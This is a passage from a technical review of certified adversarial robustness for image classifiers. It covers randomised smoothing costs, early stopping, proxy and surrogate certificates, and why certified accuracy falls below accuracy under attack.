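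The conversion also works in the other direction. Given a detector that is robust within 2ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust within ε. If the detector accepts the received input z, the classifier returns the detector's label for z. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε of z for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε of z and the detector accepts x. Any input it finds is within 2ε of x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

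Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The search is intractable for a neural network, so the result is mainly useful for judging whether claims about detectors are plausible.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. The implied classifiers would be extremely slow, so the claims weren't impossible, but Tramèr argues that more computation at run time is unlikely to produce such a large gain. Weak testing is a more likely explanation, since most of the detectors' developers had not tried adaptive attacks.

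Certified results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% at twice that budget, 8/255, with both correct labels and rejections of altered images counted as successes.

That detector's network has an extra label that means "abstain", and the developer proves before deployment that alterations of test images lead to either the correct label or the extra one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses several such labels, which raised certified accuracy by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10. The deployed system only has to run the network, but it doesn't certify individual answers at run time, and the guarantee is about a population of inputs.

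### The certified region must contain the original input

Theorem 5.4 requires x to lie in the region around z that the certifier checked. This is automatic for norm balls, which are symmetric, but not for asymmetric alterations. Suppose an attacker can only brighten pixels, by up to 0.1. If a received pixel has brightness 0.6, the original was between 0.5 and 0.6. A certificate for further brightening applies to values from 0.6 to 0.7, so it does not cover a darker original. The certifier has to cover every input from which the attacker could have produced z.

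Rotating an image and then turning it back by the same angle does not usually restore it exactly, because interpolation loses detail. A rotated pixel usually falls between the pixels of the original grid, so software interpolates, computing the pixel's brightness as a weighted average of its neighbours.

Shifting a row of pixels by half a pixel and then back may not restore the original. If the row is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, averaging neighbours gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Similarly, rotating an image and then rotating it back may not restore it, so a certificate for all further rotations of a rotated image may not cover the image that the attacker started with.

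Fischer and colleagues' distributional guarantee for rotations only required estimating the interpolation error on training images. Their individual guarantee requires a limit on that error that holds for the image received, computed without access to the original.

To obtain the individual guarantee, they work backwards from z to the set of all possible originals:

1. For each pixel of z, find the part of the original image that its brightness could have come from, given the angles that the attacker may use.
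2. Treat the brightness as a weighted average of four original pixels. Solve for one of them while letting the other three take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a range for that pixel.
3. Several pixels of z may give ranges for the same original pixel. Keep only the values consistent with all of them.
4. Repeat the calculation with the new ranges in place of 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues do this ten times.

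For example, suppose a received pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and one original pixel has a weight of 0.4 in the average. The other three pixels have a total weight of 0.6 and a maximum brightness of 1, so they contribute at most 0.6. The original pixel must contribute at least 0.3, so its brightness is at least 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In practice the angle is unknown, so the method allows for every weight that the possible angles could produce. It also splits the angles into small intervals and discards any interval that leaves a pixel with no possible value.

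This gives a lowest and a highest brightness for every pixel of the original. The system then uses two layers of smoothing. The outer layer takes a vote over random rotations of z. The inner layer adds random noise to the pixels, so that small errors in brightness don't change its label. If the inner layer can tolerate the interpolation error for every possible original, the outer vote can be certified as though rotations combined exactly.

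Fischer and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees in either direction. For each attack, they tried 100 random angles and kept the one that gave the base classifier the largest error. The smoothed system classified 98% of the attacked images correctly, and it certified that 76% of those had the same label as the original. It therefore both correctly classified and certified about 74% of the attacked images, taking roughly 46 seconds per image.

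For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the system classified 71% of attacked images correctly and certified 88% of those, or about 62% of the total. This test used only 100 images, so the figures are less precise.

Random angles are a fairly weak attack, so a better one might push accuracy below 98%. The certificates, however, hold against any rotation within the limit, with a small chance of error from the sampling. The certification rates are unusually realistic because Fischer and colleagues measured them on attacked images, although an attacker trying to make the system abstain could probably lower them.

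The method is hard to extend to larger images because the ranges for the original pixels can become too wide to be useful. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but this figure is measured over a test set and doesn't guarantee the result for a single input. Fischer and colleagues object that an earlier version of *TSS* needs the unaltered image, which a deployed system doesn't have.

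### What the operator may conclude

The operator knows whether the input received a certificate but not whether someone altered it, or by how much. A certificate therefore shows only that if someone altered the input by no more than ε, the alteration didn't change the prediction. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and Montague, 2023) stresses that practical attacks still exist outside the certified region. An attacker who goes beyond ε can obtain a valid certificate for a wrong label.

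When the certifier fails to certify an input, the operator can't conclude that it was attacked. The input may be an ordinary one near the decision boundary, or the certifier may have been too imprecise to find a proof. The table applies when the certifier is sound and alterations are measured in the same norm as the certificate.

| Input received | Certified at ε | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The prediction is stable, but it may be wrong. | The prediction may be right or wrong, and abstaining doesn't indicate an attack. |
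| Altered within ε | The prediction is the same as for the original, but both may be wrong. | The alteration may or may not have changed the prediction. |
| Altered beyond ε | The prediction is stable around the received input, but may differ from the prediction for the original. | The alteration may or may not have changed the prediction. |

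## The cost of certifying, and cheaper guarantees that hold on average

Certifying an input as it arrives can take from one to 100,000 runs of the network. Some recent methods need much less computation, but most of them replace the per-input guarantee with a limit on the system's average error rate.

### Costs at each stage

Robustness requires extra computation when developers train a model, when they evaluate it before deployment, and each time the deployed system makes a prediction. The table gives rough amounts, with evaluation and prediction measured in forward passes per image. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input.

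| Method | Training, compared with ordinary training | Evaluating one test image | Each deployed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3 to 30 times the computation | 40 forward and backward passes for a 40-step PGD attack, and far more for AutoAttack | 1, with no certificate |
| Randomised smoothing | About the same, with noise added to the images | Up to 100,000 | 100 to 1,000 for a label, 2,000 to 100,000 with a certificate |
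| Interval bounds | About 3 times | About 3 | 1, or about 3 with a certificate |
| Branch-and-bound | Depends on the training method | As many as the time limit allows | Usually too slow to certify |
| Lipschitz bounds | Ordinary training plus the work of bounding each layer's constant | 1 | 1, including the certificate |

Adversarial training requires heavy computation once, during training, whereas smoothing requires it every time the system certifies an input. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. A service that certified a million images a day would need roughly 1,270 of these cards running around the clock. With 2,000 copies per image it would need about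 25, and with one pass per image a single card would finish in under 20 minutes.

Smoothing is still slow on newer hardware. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed it with 100,000 copies of each image on Nvidia A100 processors. A CIFAR-10 image took 9.8 seconds, and an ImageNet image took 123.5 seconds with a large vision transformer. A CIFAR-10 image took 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, and 690.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4 running a compact network.

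The individual guarantee for rotated images takes even longer to compute, relative to image size. Fischer and colleagues needed 45 to 160 seconds for each MNIST digit, because every vote in their outer layer of smoothing requires its own vote in the inner layer.

Smoothing needs little memory. The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a system can process them one at a time or divide them among many processors. *Position* notes that this partly makes up for the number of passes.

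Bound propagation needs more memory as networks grow. Interval bounds add only two numbers per neuron, but linear relaxations store formulas. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, writing an upper and a lower formula for each neuron in terms of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image takes about 61 million coefficients, or roughly 250 megabytes. *Position* describes the time and memory these methods require as infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional inputs.

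### How the number of copies limits the radius

It is easy to calculate how far the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Suppose all n copies get the same label, whose true share of the vote is p. The chance of this is pⁿ. A certifier working at 99.9% confidence can rule out only those values of p for which this chance is below 0.001, so the highest lower bound it can obtain is

pA ≥ 0.001^(1/n)

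Putting this into the simplified radius formula gives a ceiling of σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 2,000 | 0.9965 | 2.7σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

The returns diminish quickly. A radius of 4σ takes at least 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

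Certifying a small radius takes far fewer copies. If σ is 0.5, a radius of 0.14 requires a lower bound of only 0.61, which 14 copies can establish if they all receive the same label. A system that always samples 2,000 copies therefore wastes most of them on easy images.

### Stopping early

Checking the bound after each copy and stopping when it is high enough would save copies but break the guarantee, because each check is another chance for a false certificate.

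One remedy is to fix ten checkpoints in advance and allow a 0.01% chance of error at each, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 0.1%. If one of the checkpoints were at 19 copies, an image with unanimous votes would need 19 copies instead of 14.

A more efficient remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the chosen probability. Václav Voráček built one for smoothing in 2024 using the mathematics of betting. An imaginary gambler bets that each noisy copy will get the leading label, at odds that would be fair if pA were 0.61. If pA is really 0.61 or less, the gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000. If this happens, the certifier can conclude that pA is above 0.61 and stop sampling. Staking everything each time would reach the target after 14 wins in a row, but a single loss would wipe out the gambler's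 money, so a practical method stakes less.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, this method cut the average time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 hardly changed, going from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet. Each certificate still applies to the individual input.

Early stopping saves less when the system needs a precise radius. Park and colleagues tested a version that samples up to 10,000 copies and stops once further copies seem unlikely to improve the radius by more than 1%. It used 7,281 copies on average on CIFAR-10. They then calculated the final radius with the ordinary bound, which requires the number of copies to be fixed beforehand, so the stated error rate no longer strictly holds.

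### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues went further and removed the noisy copies altogether. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, estimates the vote from one run of the network on the image as received:

1. Run the network and compute the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each signal entering the last layer changes as each pixel changes.
2. Treat the network up to that layer as if it were linear around the image. Gaussian noise in the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian noise in the scores, with a spread that the Jacobian determines. The method adds some further spread for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
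3. Replace this distribution of scores with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists and count how often the predicted label has the highest probability. Compute a lower confidence bound from the count and put it into the smoothing formula.

The draws in step 4 take little compute because each is a list of ten numbers for CIFAR-10, and none requires running the network. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image on the A100s. On the Raspberry Pi, it cut the time from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

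However, the confidence bound covers only the sampling error in step 4. It shows that the count is close to the true value for the Dirichlet distribution, but not that the Dirichlet distribution matches the real vote. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error in step 3 when the spread of the scores is small, but the limit contains a constant that they don't calculate for each image, and they don't subtract the error from the radius. The linear approximation in step 2 also assumes small noise, but noise with a σ of 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 28.

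Their results suggest the mismatch is severe. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing gave a certified accuracy of 0.8% at a radius of 0.5, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave 81.1%. With σ at 0.5, certifying that radius requires the top label to win at least 84% of the vote. Sampling 100,000 noisy copies measures the vote share to within about half a percentage point, so the 0.8% result means the correct label almost never had that much support. The new method must have overestimated the correct label's share for about four-fifths of the images.

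The smoothing theorem doesn't justify those radii, and undefended networks are usually easy to fool at this budget. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing therefore gives a fast estimate that can be badly wrong, so operators can't rely on its output as a certificate.

### Controlling the average error

Another way to save computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. A marginal guarantee limits how often a run-time check errs on average, but not whether it errs on a particular input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use such a guarantee to replace the full smoothing certificate with a proxy, a test that needs less computation.

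These guarantees limit false approvals, where the proxy approves an altered input whose prediction differs from the original's. They ensure that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of r can cause false approvals on at most 5% of inputs on average.

The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, a general method for choosing a threshold from a sample. Leave attackers aside for a moment, and suppose that the proxy approves an input when its score is above a threshold λ. The developer collects n calibration images and counts how many the proxy would wrongly approve at each value of λ. The developer then chooses the lowest λ for which

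(1 + number of wrong approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

The extra 1 counts the next input as a wrong approval. With 500 calibration images, the rule allows at most 24 wrong approvals, because (24 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 5%.

The method works if the calibration images and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next input is then no more likely to cause an error than any of the calibration images. The method doesn't assume a particular distribution or need a large sample, although a small sample requires a strict threshold.

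An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering the next input. Zargarbashi and colleagues solve this by adding random Gaussian noise to the input before the proxy scores it. The proxy's chance of approving the input then changes only gradually as the input moves, for the same reason that a smoothed vote does. If the chance of a wrong approval is q for the original, it is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ )

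for any alteration within r. The developer therefore calibrates on unaltered images with a stricter limit than 5%, namely Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). If r is 0.14 and σ is 0.5, this is 2.7%, and with 500 calibration images the rule allows 12 wrong approvals instead of 24.

The correction still holds on average when q varies between images. The curve in the formula bends downwards, so the average of the worst-case chances can't exceed the worst-case chance at the average q.

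### The proxy certificate step by step

Before deployment, the developer calibrates the proxy:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images like those the system will receive, none of them used in training.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image at radius r.
3. Add noise once to each image, run the network, and record its score for the label that won the vote.
4. Find the lowest λ that keeps wrong approvals within the stricter limit. Count an approval as wrong if the full certificate failed for that image.

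Because the certificate is sound, step 4 can treat every approval of a certified image as safe, even if an attacker alters the image within r. If an image could not be certified, the rule treats its prediction as one that an attacker can change.

After deployment, the system handles each input as follows:

1. Take a vote over 50 noisy copies to get a label.
2. Add fresh noise to the input and run the network once more.
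3. If the score for the label is above λ, approve the prediction.
4. Otherwise abstain or, in the fallback version, run the full certificate.

The proof does not fully cover this procedure. A certificate for the original input guarantees that an altered input has the same winning label in an exact vote, but if that vote is close to a tie, a sample of fifty copies can return the runner-up by chance. The full certificate detects such a mistake because it tests the label on many more copies, while the proxy tests it on only one.

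The calibration certificates also have a small chance of error. Zargarbashi and colleagues calculate that allowing for this raises the bound from 5% to at most 5.1%.

### What the proxy saves

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network and a σ of 0.5. The table shows the results at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Inputs approved | Forward passes per image | Guarantee |
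|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 | Per input |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 | On average |
| Proxy, with full smoothing as the fallback | 72.35% | 829 on average | On average |

The stand-alone proxy cuts computation by a factor of 39. Certification takes one pass, and predicting the label takes another 50. Of all test images, 48.5% were both approved by the proxy and correctly classified, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing.

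The fallback version approves 2.29 percentage points more inputs than full smoothing. This isn't an improvement, because the extra inputs are images that the proxy approved and full smoothing would have rejected. An attacker may be able to change the predictions for these images.

How much compute the fallback takes depends on how often the proxy rejects an input. In the compute calculation, the proxy rejected 39.9% of images, slightly fewer than in the stand-alone test, so the average was 50 + 1 + 0.399 × 1,950 ≈ 829 passes. Only answers from the full certificate still have a per-input guarantee, and the system can record which ones they are.

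Both versions work less well at larger radii because the corrected limit becomes very strict. With n calibration images, the smallest possible value of the calibration formula is 1/(n + 1), so a stricter limit also requires more images before the proxy can approve anything.

| Radius | Corrected limit | Minimum calibration images | Approved by full smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Average passes with fallback |
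|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 36 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 62 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 244 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | About 1,200 | 45.5% | None | No saving |

Another version uses more computation during calibration. The developer estimates each calibration image's chance of approval from 20,000 noisy copies instead of one. With a vision transformer and a diffusion denoiser, this raised the share approved at a radius of 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, and it allowed the proxy to approve 38.9% at 0.75. Calibrating on 400 images takes 8 million passes, but the developer only has to do it once.

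The version that needs the least compute uses a single noisy pass for both the label and the approval. It doesn't need the full certificate even during calibration. However, its label depends on one random draw, so the same image can get different labels on different runs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked the proxy on CIFAR-10 with a form of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. At a radius of 0.12, the attack caused false approvals on 0.69% of inputs, below the permitted 5%.

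A Lipschitz network is the main alternative for an operator who can run only one pass per input. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the same radius for the largest LipNeXt model. This is about seven points below the proxy's 48.5%, but every certificate is a proof for the input received, and the label needs no extra passes. The proxy has the advantage of working with an existing network.

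### RRISE

Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, is even cheaper at run time. It trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the result of the smoothing vote from the image without any noise:

1. Run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the original network and record each label's share of the vote.
2. Copy the network and retrain its last layer to predict these shares.
3. On a calibration set, compare the surrogate's prediction for its top label with a lower bound from real votes. Choose a correction δ large enough to cover the overestimate on all but a chosen fraction of the images.
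4. For each new input, run the surrogate once, subtract δ from its top share q, and report a radius of σΦ⁻¹(q − δ) if q − δ is above 0.5.

For example, if q is 0.90, δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.85) ≈ 0.26.

Most of the computation happens before deployment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so step 1 takes 500 million passes. Lin and colleagues put the equivalent step for an earlier surrogate method at 180 to 190 hours. RRISE makes up for this initial computation after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs when compared with sampling 10,000 copies per input, and after about 165,000 to 425,000 inputs when compared with methods that adapt the number of copies to each input.

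On CIFAR-10, RRISE correctly classified and certified 70.3% of test images at some radius above zero, compared with 70.9% for full sampling. But both figures allow a 25% chance of error, and RRISE allots 24.9 points of that to overestimates by its surrogate. Smoothing normally allows 0.1%, so the close match is weak evidence of how RRISE would perform at the confidence levels a security application needs.

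More fundamentally, the guarantee assumes the received input comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, which is reasonable for unaltered inputs but not for attacked ones. The surrogate is an ordinary network that sees the input without noise, so an attacker can search for a small alteration that makes it output a wrong label with a large radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise and using a stricter limit, but RRISE does neither. RRISE can estimate how robust the smoothed classifier is on unaltered images, but it can't protect a system from an attacker who supplies its inputs.

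### What an average leaves out

The 5% limit on the proxy's false approvals is a share of all inputs, including those it rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, almost 9% of its approvals could be false without violating the guarantee. An operator can't tell whether a particular approved prediction is one of them.

The error rate also varies by class. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured what share of the images accepted by the proxy would have failed full certification. The average was about 6%, but it was 3.8% for ships and about 12% for cats and deer. Errors were most common just above the acceptance threshold, at 10% to 11% for images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth of images.

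A separate threshold for each class would correct some of this imbalance, but each class would need its own calibration images. At a radius of 0.5, each class needs at least 244 images, or 244,000 for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Running 2,000 noisy copies of each image would take almost 500 million passes.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a proxy that exceeds the limit. In 500 trials on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the error rate on unaltered images averaged 2.9% with 100 calibration images, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With 5,000 images, the average was almost the same, but the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points. Using more calibration images therefore makes the proxy more predictable, even if it approves no more inputs.

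As with certified accuracy, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which images to submit. Someone who submits only pictures of deer, or only images that would fail full certification, can cause false approvals more than 5% of the time.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because the proxy draws fresh noise each time. If an altered image with a changed label has a 10% chance of approval, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it approved at least once. With full smoothing, that chance is at most about 1%.

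A change in the ordinary inputs can also invalidate the threshold. The developer can recalibrate it with a few hundred recent images, which need no labels but must be free of attacks. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

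## Why certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under attack

A model's certified accuracy can be lower than its accuracy under attack because the certifier fails to prove that some robust predictions are robust, or because the attack misses some vulnerable ones. When the two figures come from different models, the gap can also reflect a real difference in robustness, because a model trained to be easy to certify can be less robust than one trained against attacks.

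### The best certified figures

The highest recent certified accuracies without sampling come from LipNeXt, the Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues scaled up to two billion parameters.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
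| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures all come from one network, while Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each budget. Randomised smoothing does much better on ImageNet. With a diffusion denoiser, it certified 71% of test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the accuracies under attack given earlier, which allow much larger ℓ2 changes to the image. The best ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack is also 71%, but its ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 6.1 on a 224 × 224 colour image, about twelve times the 0.5 that the certificates cover. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher than the RobustBench leader's 75.28%, but the leader's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes about twelve times as large as the 36/255 used for LipNeXt.

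Results at different budgets can still give a lower bound on the gap. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet model scored 47.6% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 2. It should score at least that at a budget of 1, since the larger budget allows every alteration that the smaller one does. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a budget of 1 is therefore at least 25 points below that model's accuracy under attack at the same budget.

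At the same norm and budget, the gap between a single model's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy can be large or almost zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues scored 69.2% under PGD and had a certified accuracy of 58.4%. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it scored 29.4% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 29.0%. Both figures are far below the 75.28% that the RobustBench leader scores under attack at that budget. The seven-layer network doesn't hold the certified record, but De Palma and colleagues describe the gap between the best empirical and the best certified results as wide in general.

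### Proofs that fail on robust images

Salman and colleagues ran an attack, an exact solver and two linear relaxations on the same small MNIST networks, which lets us divide the gap among its causes. The table compares two networks of the same design at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one given adversarial training with PGD and the other given certified training with a linear relaxation. The solver had a one-hour time limit, so it left some images undecided for the PGD-trained network.

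| Share of test digits | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Correct under PGD | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Robust, at most (exact solver) | 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Robust, at least (exact solver) | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Certified by the tightest relaxation | 38.4% | 82.8% |
| Certified by a faster relaxation | 28.7% | 81.7% |

For the adversarially trained network, accuracy under PGD is 55.5 points higher than the accuracy the faster relaxation can certify. At least 37 of those points are robust images that the relaxation failed to certify, at least 0.4 are vulnerable images that the attack missed, and the remaining 18 are images that the solver couldn't decide.

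The tightest relaxation recovers fewer than ten points. It encloses the graph of each ReLU in the smallest possible triangle, so no method that treats each ReLU separately can do better. Some certifiers solve the dual problem instead, but Salman and colleagues proved that these face the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The slower methods described earlier, which relax several neurons together or split the problem into cases, can exceed this limit.

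Certified training removed most of the gap. For the second network, accuracy under PGD is only five points higher than the accuracy the faster relaxation certifies. Its exact robust accuracy is 85.6%, while the adversarially trained network's is at most 83.8%. On this easy task, certified training made the model more robust while lowering its accuracy on unaltered digits by less than one point.

Brau and colleagues point out that Lipschitz certificates are loose wherever the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. Suppose a network with a constant of 1 has a single score, positive for "panda" and negative for "gibbon". If an image scores 0.2 and the score falls by only 0.5 per unit of distance towards the nearest boundary point, the boundary is 0.4 away but the certified radius is 0.2.

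### Smoothing and the number of pixels

ℓ∞ budgets on large images are particularly hard to certify with randomised smoothing. A Gaussian certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of at least 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and at least 6.1 to cover 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image.

Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so the ImageNet budget requires a σ of at least 1.6. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would obscure most images.

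The ℓ2 ball also contains far more changes than the ℓ∞ budget allows, including ones that concentrate the whole ℓ2 distance in a few pixels. A model can be robust to every change within the ℓ∞ budget and still fail to get the certificate because it is vulnerable to a change in the ℓ2 ball that exceeds that budget.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, measured how much accuracy extra noise costs, using CIFAR-10 networks with the same noise in training and certification:

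| σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.6% | 0.429 |
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 0.508 |
| 1.00 | 45.9% | 0.492 |

The average radius counts misclassified images as zero, so beyond some point the extra errors outweigh the larger radii. Some of the loss comes from poor settings. When Nandi and colleagues trained with a σ of 1.00 but certified with 0.80, accuracy rose to 47.0% and the average radius to 0.531.

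### Attacks that miss failures

Weak attacks usually explain less of the gap than loose proofs, but their share grows as the proofs improve. Salman and colleagues also tested a network produced by certified training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It classified 42.7% of digits correctly under PGD, its exact robust accuracy was 40.2%, and the tightest relaxation certified 39.8%. The weakness of the attack therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the gap between accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy.

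The error can be larger. In the experiment by Tjeng and colleagues described earlier, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten points at a budget of 0.4.

The exact robustness of bigger networks is rarely known, but a tight certificate limits how much an attack can have missed. The certified accuracy of De Palma and colleagues' interval-trained network is on average only 0.4 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack can't have overestimated the network's robustness by more than that on average. This is good evidence that AutoAttack works well on networks of that kind, but much weaker evidence about defences that mask their gradients, because certified training tends to produce smooth networks that are easy to attack properly.

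### Training that over-regularises the model

Certified training over-regularises a network if keeping the certifier's bounds tight also prevents the network from learning useful features. The certificates may then be almost exact, but the network itself is less robust.

De Palma and colleagues' results show this at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a network adversarially trained with ten-step PGD scored 40.1%, while a network of the same design scored 29.4% after interval training. Loose proofs can't explain this difference, because both figures come from attacks. Weak attacks could explain it only if AutoAttack had overestimated the PGD-trained network's robustness by more than ten points.

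Their main question was whether certified training could improve accuracy under attack if developers tuned it for that purpose. They used a blended training objective:

(error under attack)¹⁻ᵅ × (pessimistic error from interval bounds)ᵅ

The blend is adversarial training when α is 0 and interval training when α is 1. Earlier work chose α to maximise certified accuracy, whereas De Palma and colleagues chose it to maximise accuracy under AutoAttack on held-out images. The blend used a single-gradient-step attack, which takes less compute than PGD. Training on one-step attacks alone risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist those attacks but loses almost all its resistance to multi-step ones.

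| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ten-step PGD training, under attack | Blended training, under attack | Interval training, under attack | Interval training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.1% | 38.4% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.1% | 20.7% | 21.7% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Certified training doesn't always reduce robustness. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack collapsed to 0.2% with one-step adversarial training alone, and adding the interval term raised it to 14.8%. Interval training alone, which uses no attacks, did better than both this combination and ten-step PGD training.

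These gains are limited. A model that is right 16.7% of the time is of little use when random guessing among ten classes scores 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PGD training remained clearly better. Depth also limits the gains, because interval bounds widen with every layer. In a deeper standard network, the interval error before training was more than ten billion times larger than in the seven-layer one, and certified training did less well relative to PGD training.

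The setting that gives the highest accuracy under attack can also give zero certified accuracy. At 8/255, the blended network scored 38.4% under attack, but interval bounds certified none of its predictions, and none of the adversarially trained networks' predictions either. Interval bounds are the loosest check, so a tighter certifier would probably prove some of these predictions robust.

Lipschitz networks lose accuracy on unaltered images when they are trained for a larger perturbation budget. LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images is 57.0% when Hu and colleagues train it for a budget of 36/255, but 41.0% for a budget of 1. AOL, an older Lipschitz design, shows a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. Without generated training images, it certifies 49.0% at 108/255, compared with 43.3% for LipNeXt, but classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

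### Whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable

Many researchers believe that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. Mangal and colleagues trace this belief partly to a mathematical example by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in which each input has one reliable feature and many weak ones.

In a simplified version, the label is +1 or −1. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 1,000 faint features equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the faint features is right about 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move their expected average from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack,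 so the developer has to give up about 5 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked inputs to get robustness.

Mangal and colleagues object that this example doesn't resemble the tasks for which people want robustness. The noise in the example is unlimited, so two natural inputs can be almost identical and have different labels. A robust classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. But people assume that a tiny change to a picture of a panda or a gibbon doesn't alter the right answer.

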